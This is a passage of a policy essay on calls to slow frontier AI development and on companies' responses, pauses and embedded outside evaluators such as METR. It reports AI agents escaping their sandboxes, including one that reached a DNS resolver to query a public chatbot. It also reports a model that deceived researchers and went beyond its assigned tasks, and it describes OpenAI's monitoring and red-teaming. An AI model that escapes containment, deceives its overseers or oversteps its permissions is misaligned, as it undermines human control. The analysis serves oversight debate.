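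The best reply to Häggström's comparison is that a careful driver in fog doesn't have to choose between 50 and zero, because she can drive at whatever speed lets her stop within the distance she can see. Pacing, as Amodei defines it, is supposed to work the same way. A company moves on only once evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards are adequate, so it would have to stop if they could confirm nothing. Häggström's comparison therefore fits the 14-day wait, which lasts the same time whatever anyone finds, better than it fits Amodei's definition.

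But the reply works only if evaluators can see the edge before the company reaches it, and today's tests and monitoring give little assurance that they can. If evaluators can barely see it, a company that took Amodei's definition seriously would have to do roughly what Häggström wants.

Häggström also rejects the excuse that other companies would continue. He considers it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. That principle is hard to disagree with. The dispute is about whether one company's stop would delay anything, or whether another company would take its place.

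Venkatesh Rao supports pacing for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) addresses people who want AI to advance quickly and argues that pacing leads to faster progress in the end. His subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about how hurrying causes mistakes that lose more time than it saves. The July break-in fits this argument. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after its agents escaped, and might have lost less time if it had first secured its sandboxes properly. On this view, pacing is closer to good engineering than to a sacrifice, and someone could favour it without worrying about extinction.

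Companies still have too little reason to slow down on their own, because a company that waits bears the losses alone, while the whole industry benefits from the accidents that don't happen. That is why Amodei needs governments to help them slow down together. He also wants more time before models reach critical levels, so pacing that brought those levels closer would defeat his purpose. Pacing could delay the models of the next two years and still lead to more progress over twenty, for example by preventing a disaster after which governments shut the industry down. But it has to slow development over those two years, or it gains no time for safety work.

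## Altman's agreement and what OpenAI did next

In a four-sentence first reply to Amodei, Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing this a great deal in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", promised that OpenAI would give them such access too, and said the company would have more to share soon. The blogger Manton Reece, who quoted the reply in a post also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, remarked that the two men don't agree on very much.

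Before Amodei published, Altman had talked at a company meeting about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wrote, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), that if OpenAI couldn't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first.

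The reply committed OpenAI only to the evaluators. Altman didn't say how much the company would slow down or which models it would delay.

### Altman's longer statement

On 13 September Altman warned that people might lose control of powerful AI systems and that power over AI might end up in a few hands. He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing does not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also accepted that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle.

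Amodei and Altman agreed on most practical points. Both wanted outside scrutiny and common standards, and both expected progress to continue. They differed more on the risks. Amodei's essay lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and his concern about power is mainly that authoritarian states might get the technology. Altman's second danger is broader because it includes the possibility that a few American companies could hold too much power.

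That worry complicates the case for the leading labs slowing down together. If a handful of companies agree among themselves how fast AI may advance, they gain power over everyone else who depends on it. Lehane had given OpenAI's answer a few days earlier, when he complained that frontier labs largely set their own rules and said he wanted democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead.

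They also gave different reasons for slowing down. Amodei wants time for safety work to catch up, while Altman spoke of maintaining confidence. Lehane had similarly argued that a technical lead is worth little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Safety and confidence usually go together, but a company can also keep the public's confidence because people haven't heard about its failures.

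Amodei and Lehane also differed on when to slow down. Amodei wanted to start immediately, writing that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Under that policy, a company can continue at full speed until a particular system fails to meet a standard. Altman's reply was closer to Amodei's position than to Lehane's, so it went somewhat further than the policy OpenAI had stated three days before.

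### The slowdown that came before the call

OpenAI had used the word "pacing" for its own conduct almost four weeks before Amodei's essay. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

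One reason for the pause was the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman had called "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Semafor. The other was preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "Critical". Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, but that its policy had already committed it to pausing at that level. The policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025 and requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

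OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The work included closer monitoring of the company's strongest models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the staff responsible. Those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

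OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed supply of computing power, those models would do about a sixth less work. This modest slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does, whereas a pause ends after a few days or weeks.

Even so, OpenAI began training a model more powerful than Astra ten days after the announcement. This didn't necessarily break the hold, which covered reinforcement learning, because a new model normally goes through pretraining first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

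### The September pause

On 20 September, eight days after Altman's reply, another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox. It was taking a test of how well it could search for information, and it was not supposed to have internet access. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its improved security in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

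The incident was much smaller than the one in July, but it showed that two months of expensive repairs had missed a way out. OpenAI disclosed it on Friday 25 September and said it was pausing training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Inference means running a model, which reinforcement learning requires because the model has to attempt tasks during training.

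OpenAI decided to resume training only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which implies it began on the day of the escape. But Condon dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause about six days. Carroll's use of the word "remains" supports the earlier start.

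OpenAI described the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Reuters reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the company had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses, so the exercise was also useful to people outside OpenAI.

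KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and that it now barred internet access during frontier training. The article doesn't list pretraining among the activities that resumed, so pretraining may never have stopped. If so, OpenAI could have kept preparing its next generation of models while it secured the current one.

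### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

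Customers want agents to persist, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle needs constant supervision. But sometimes the obstacle is a permission the agent doesn't have. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which is where the failures occurred.

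Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all. The difference matters less because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). Customers waited at most two months longer for an improved Astra than OpenAI had planned.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It described containing models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the requirements slowed releases, since OpenAI gave up a planned product. But the overall effect is hard to judge without knowing when OpenAI would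 otherwise have released its other models.

OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same week that it announced the training pause. Writing about its decision to hold back GPT-6.1, Gangwar describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed", while Beaumont presents the decision as part of OpenAI's effort to slow down.

### Pacing, or safety decisions about particular models?

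Amodei's definition of pacing requires both adequate safety work and outside confirmation of it. The September pause meets at most the first requirement, because OpenAI chose the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems during a separate pilot review, and Reuters reports that they had not verified the company's fixes for those either.

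The repairs Reuters describes were also to the sandbox. Amodei rightly counts that as safety work, but a better sandbox only limits what a misaligned agent can do and doesn't make it less likely to misbehave.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the definition better in one way, because OpenAI gave up a product after judging the model's alignment inadequate. But it was a decision about release, and withholding a model from customers slows the growth of capabilities only if it also slows work on the model's successors. A company's staff can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1.

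OpenAI came closest to pacing in August, when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. This restrained capabilities during development. Amodei's essay can't have caused the hold, because it came out in September, and OpenAI's own policy already required safeguards for models as capable as it thought Astra might be.

OpenAI's measures so far look like stricter safety decisions about particular models and systems, which slowed the company down as a side effect. The two training pauses add up to about 25 days, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. This comparison slightly understates OpenAI's slowdown because it leaves out the hold on the largest run and the burden of monitoring. But nothing OpenAI has announced amounts to a decision to improve its models more slowly overall.

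The most direct evidence of such a decision would be OpenAI's original schedule for training and releasing its models. If the company published it, anyone could compare it with what happened. A record of how fast its models improved would also help. OpenAI says it has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If improvement slowed after August, the pauses probably had an effect, but if it continued at the old rate, OpenAI may have made up the lost time elsewhere.

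Even a measured slowdown in OpenAI's training could have a cause other than Altman's agreement. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The company might train more slowly because it needs its machines to serve customers.

A delay that no incident forced would be stronger evidence of intent. Anthropic gave an example on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that Amodei called the delay proactive. Altman proposed limits on superintelligence the same day, but those concern future systems and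 don't show that OpenAI is slowing down now.

OpenAI has proposed a practice that could provide better evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. If outside evaluators could read the documentation and OpenAI stopped a run because they found it inadequate, OpenAI would be pacing in Amodei's sense.

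## Musk's support and the division among other companies

An hour after the announcement, Musk replied to Amodei with only "Dario is right". Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Musk agreed before Altman did, but of the two, only Altman promised to do anything. Constantin counted two labs with a common commitment that day, Anthropic and OpenAI. Reports from the following weeks mention no evaluators, delays or changes to training plans at Musk's company, SpaceXAI.

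Within three days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had both opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn’t need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Google DeepMind and Microsoft were closer to Amodei's position, though each had reservations.

### Musk's record

Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company, then called xAI, less than four months later. The proposed pause applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have held back OpenAI while leaving a newcomer free to catch up.

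Musk's actions around the time of the essay don't look like a slowdown either. In late August, he argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) found his reason impossible to follow. On 15 September, three days after the endorsement, Fortune reported that Musk was living in an Airstream trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet, at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. By 21 September, the company had released Grok 4.7, a new version of its main model, with safety upgrades and better handling of long tasks, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

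In June, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网科技, describes Kim's claim that he repeatedly criticised xAI for failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok, and that he was particularly worried it might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The companies had not responded to his allegations when the report appeared.

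### Is Musk sincere?

Musk's continued construction in Memphis doesn't show whether he meant his endorsement of Amodei's plan. If he would most like every lab to slow down, but would rather have every lab race than slow down alone himself, he would endorse the plan and keep building until the others agreed to stop. He would also keep building if he had endorsed the plan only for good publicity.

In 2023 Musk asked for a pause, no leading lab paused, and he started a lab, which is consistent with having wanted the pause. The release of Grok 4.7 is also weak evidence against his sincerity, because SpaceXAI must have done most of the work on it before Amodei published anything, and OpenAI was also releasing models that month.

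Better evidence of Musk's support would come from steps that make a joint slowdown more likely without SpaceXAI losing its place in the race. One such step is admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow development. Altman promised to do so an hour and a half after Musk's post, and Musk could have made the same promise. He could also have defended the idea in public. President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September, and three days later Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since. Grech also says that Musk gave up nothing by writing his three words, which is fair.

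SpaceXAI was also slow to answer questions. On 28 September, New York City Council subpoenaed Musk and the company to testify about AI safety, and allowed them to send a representative. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google appeared at the hearing on 5 October, but SpaceX did not. It agreed to testify only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which draws on CNBC. CBS New York's *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) confirms that it appeared at the later session. Missing the first hearing doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can have legal reasons for avoiding a city council. Still, we can learn more from its absence than from the data centre, because attending would not have slowed SpaceXAI's research.

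Musk may well want a joint slowdown, but he has done little to bring one about. His private wishes matter less to Amodei's plan than whether SpaceXAI would sign a binding agreement and let outsiders check its compliance, and he committed to neither when he said "Dario is right."

### Google and Microsoft: who should be in charge

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei on X but made no promise about Google's own models. He thought the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

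Hassabis had already made his own proposal in mid-July, a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He called for a new US-led standards body that would test new frontier models for threats to national security, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. He also wanted international regulators to act immediately, according to TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026).

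Hassabis's plan is compatible with Amodei's, but they differ on who controls testing. Under Amodei's first step, each company invites its own evaluators, whereas Hassabis's standards body could hold every company to the same tests. To catch incidents like the one in July, however, that body would need access to models during development as well as after they are finished.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed with more of Amodei's plan but was more worried about who would run it. In a post on 13 September he welcomed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", and wanted the industry to turn these ideas into working mechanisms. But he insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control the process, and that countries, academics and the wider industry should all have a say, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping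 Humanity* (2026).

Nadella promised to publish a code of conduct for MAI, Microsoft's own family of models, and to consult the public on it. Such a code can govern how a model behaves without affecting how fast the company builds the next one. He didn't say that Microsoft would host evaluators or delay any training.

His other wishes could make pacing harder. He wants every organisation to be able to run its own "continuous learning loop", improving models whose weights (the trained parameters) it controls. This would spread power more widely, but capabilities would also grow in many more places, which evaluators based in a few large labs would not see. Most of these models would presumably be well behind the frontier, which makes the problem less urgent.

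Nadella also said he wants open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to flourish alongside closed ones. Pacing is a particular problem for their makers because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have copied it, so evaluators would have to find any serious fault before release. Makers outside an agreement could also catch up while the leading labs waited. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which a pact among democracies would not cover.

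Microsoft has little reason to worry about slower frontier AI development. In an essay in early December, Nadella argued that AI is already capable enough for much office work, and that firms should ask how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model (Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). Amodei had made a similar point in September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference, saying that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of its possible value. If both are right, Microsoft could keep selling useful products for years even if the next generation of models took longer to arrive.

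### Meta: each lab should set its own pace

Zuckerberg accepts that labs must train their models safely and that this may mean going slower, but he rejects a coordinated slowdown. In his post of 15 September, he wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at whatever pace safety requires. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he gave legal liability as one incentive and demand as the other, since people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Later that month, he again said that companies could pause on their own if they had safety concerns (Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026)).

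His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in early September. He wrote that the company had held it back for several months to make it safe, without first demanding that its rivals do the same. The example works as a criticism of those rivals, and it is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay without an agreement. But Muse was a product, and as with GPT-6.1 Astra, delaying its release didn't necessarily slow work on its successors.

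Customers punish some kinds of misalignment by abandoning agents that ignore instructions or delete the wrong files. The July attack is a harder case for Zuckerberg because the agents were taking an internal test, weren't serving customers, and harmed another company, Hugging Face. Even a fully informed OpenAI customer might have cared more about the quality of OpenAI's next model than about Hugging Face's security.

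Liability is a better answer, since a company that harms strangers may have to pay them. It works well when a court can trace the damage and the company can afford to pay for it. It would work much less well for the disaster Amodei fears, because few companies could pay for damage on that scale, and those that couldn't would have too little reason to prevent it.

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committing a "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, and he recommended this to others as one of the best ways to develop AI safely. If Meta kept to this, it would limit the self-improvement loop that Amodei worries about. But a large company could use most of its computing power for customers and still have an enormous amount left for research. Zuckerberg gave no percentage, and no outsider could verify one.

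### Nvidia: the danger itself

Huang goes further than Zuckerberg and disputes that there is a serious danger. He told CBS News that the world had a 0% chance of ending by 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it can. Some weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026), he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control.

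The Next Web treats this as a reversal, but Huang had repeated the condition only days before the CBS excerpt appeared. At Dreamforce, he said that companies should pause if they notice a product isn't safe, and should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one, and saw no need for new laws. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also told CBS that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. He seems to have consistently believed that a company with a problem should stop and fix it, and that the industry as a whole has no such problem.

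Even if Huang's 0% were right, it wouldn't refute Amodei's argument, because the botnet in Amodei's forecast does enormous damage without ending the world. Huang's test for pausing also concerns products, so a lab could follow his advice exactly and still have an accident like July's before it had a product to release.

It is less clear how far Huang shares Trump's opinion of the warnings. When Trump telephoned him on stage to call the fear of AI a hoax, Huang replied "you saw through all of that". PC Gamer took this as agreement in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. The Next Web notes that Huang avoided the word "hoax" and called apocalyptic predictions "not grounded in science". He later challenged Amodei in person over his warnings at a White House meeting that the Wall Street Journal described (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s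 AI warnings at the White House*).

Nvidia made no commitment of its own. It sells the chips that labs use to train and run their models, so it has a financial interest in labs buying more.

### Does a company's place in the race predict its view?

Barmann (2026) argues in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* that Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown because Meta is still trying to catch up. The wider pattern among companies partly supports this.

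| Company | Place in the race | View of a coordinated slowdown | Commitment in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Leader | For | Embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Leader | For, with changes to the details | None reported |
| SpaceXAI | Disputed | For | None reported |
| Microsoft | Behind with its own models | For, under broad control | Code of conduct for those models |
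| Meta | Behind | Against | Most computing power to go to serving people |
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips | Against | None reported |

All three leading labs support the call, and the only lab that openly opposes it trails them. Microsoft also trails them but supports the call. SpaceXAI's rank is hard to determine, because Grech lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI as one of the three most powerful labs, while the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

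A slowdown can help or hurt a company that is behind. The company can catch up while the leaders wait if the rules bind only the most capable models, as the 2023 letter proposed, but it loses if everyone has to slow down by the same amount, because the leaders keep their advantage. Amodei's plan doesn't specify which kind of slowdown it would be, so Meta has some reason to fear one that applies equally to everyone.

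A more innocent explanation for the leaders' support is that they have the most capable models and therefore see the worst behaviour first. Seven companies are too few to show whether this or self-interest explains their support. The chief executives also don't speak for everyone who works at their companies. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed the employees' statement in July, along with dozens of his colleagues. They asked for the tools to pace AI development, and Zuckerberg could support that request without agreeing to use the tools.

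## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can see when an AI company releases models, but not when it trains them, how much computing power it uses, or what its staff do with unreleased models. The public knows that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model only from Amodei's announcement. If the company had quietly started in November after all, hardly anyone outside could have known. Rivals can't see this activity either, and a company that suspects the others of cheating has less reason to keep its own promise to slow down. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are meant to monitor this activity from inside the companies.

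A promise also has to be precise enough to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but speaks only for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that AI companies' current safety claims are far too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. A promise to take "adequate time" over safety has the same problem, while a promise not to start pretraining before January is mostly precise enough to check.

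### What the evaluators examine

Evaluators are supposed to check that the company keeps its commitments and to assess its training pipelines as well as its finished models. A pipeline includes the data, the practice tasks and the rules for scoring the model's attempts. If a scoring rule rewards a model for passing a test by any means, an evaluator who reads the rule can see the fault, but one who tests only the finished model may miss it because the model may behave well during testing.

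Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the cybersecurity company XBOW, has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a CNBC report, describes his view that evaluators can establish whether a model is able to do something dangerous by giving it tasks and reading its answers. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, he says, they may also need the model's instructions, tools and permissions, the security controls around it, and logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that no evaluator tested.

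Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, warned in October that access alone isn't enough. She said evaluators also need expertise suited to the system, and that their results are hard to compare when they use inconsistent methods (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after the essay. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should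 report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

The six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Constantin described the offer in September as including desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes both report that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain predefined kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

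METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Those terms are broader than the ones EconoTimes describes, so they may belong to a separate agreement. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what kind of evidence was missing.

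Secrecy had mattered much less in the spring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

The difference probably comes from the subject. A company can usually describe a misbehaving agent without helping its competitors much, but they would like to know the details of how it has accelerated its own research. Anyone verifying a slowdown needs those details too. Anthropic's reason for the redactions also fits its own plan, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would help everyone go faster.

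Another reason for caution is that every outsider with deep access is one more target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near-misses.

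Even with these limits, METR has used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

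### OpenAI and the other companies

Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI, but the work METR has since published about the company came from a shorter visit. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misaligned agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic by March.

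Short visits can be very useful, but visitors usually come to answer a particular question. A resident evaluator can also notice things that nobody thought to ask about. For example, an outsider who talked to several of OpenAI's teams might have realised that the agents' messages were significant before the July attack, though OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity and didn't.

More companies may soon have evaluators, because those that signed the White House accord on superintelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

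### How independent is METR?

METR describes itself as a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates. Donations provide most of its funding, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

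SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't meaningfully restrain Anthropic because it lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that bind accountants.

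The objection about staff is hard to answer, since METR has six people inside a company with hundreds of employees. The social ties are also a weakness, but they are hard to avoid in a small field where most people who understand frontier models have worked or trained together. METR's refusal to take company money matters more, because an evaluator with other income can lose access without losing its funding.

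Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it also says Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If Accenture receives part of Anthropic's $1 billion, or wants to keep selling services built on Claude, then it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic that METR doesn't have.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

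Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that a bank supervisor's job is fundamentally different from the one Amodei proposes for evaluators. The table draws on her account of what supervisors can do.

| | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The law requires it | Anthropic invited them |
| Access to records | The bank has a legal duty to hand them over | Anthropic grants it |
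| Power over the business | Can stop an activity, limit growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close the bank | None |
| Funding | Public agencies, some of which charge banks compulsory fees | Donations and free use of models |
| Removal | The bank can't send them away | Anthropic can end their access |
| Publication | They keep most examination findings confidential | They may publish, after redactions |

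The row on funding needs a qualification, because the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from those banks. A bank can't refuse to pay because it dislikes its examiners, which limits the harm to the agency's independence. Governments could fund AI evaluators in the same way, by charging frontier labs a compulsory fee that the labs don't control.

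Only the last row favours the evaluators. The public rarely learns what an examiner thinks of a particular bank, whereas METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's threshold. But Hill thinks that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

Bank supervision sometimes fails too, as Hill acknowledges. Supervisors have missed major collapses, and critics often accuse them afterwards of having grown too close to the banks. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June Congress's watchdog again criticized the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. AI companies and their evaluators could agree to rotation now, although the shortage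 of qualified people would make it difficult.

A legal mandate doesn't guarantee close supervision either. Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said he was limiting how many days examiners could spend at banks, as part of a wider effort to narrow supervision (Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). A future government could similarly limit AI evaluators' time inside the companies.

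### Can monitoring work without penalties?

Karpf thinks that without government enforcement, the industry will capture its monitors. He points to the lack of fines and to pay. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth as much for the same skills, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to embarrass the company.

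Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison fits his worry about money better than his point about government. The law required Enron to have an outside audit, and Andersen faced legal penalties, but this was not enough while Andersen depended on the fees Enron paid it for auditing and consulting. METR does not depend on such fees, though its staff may still want better-paid jobs.

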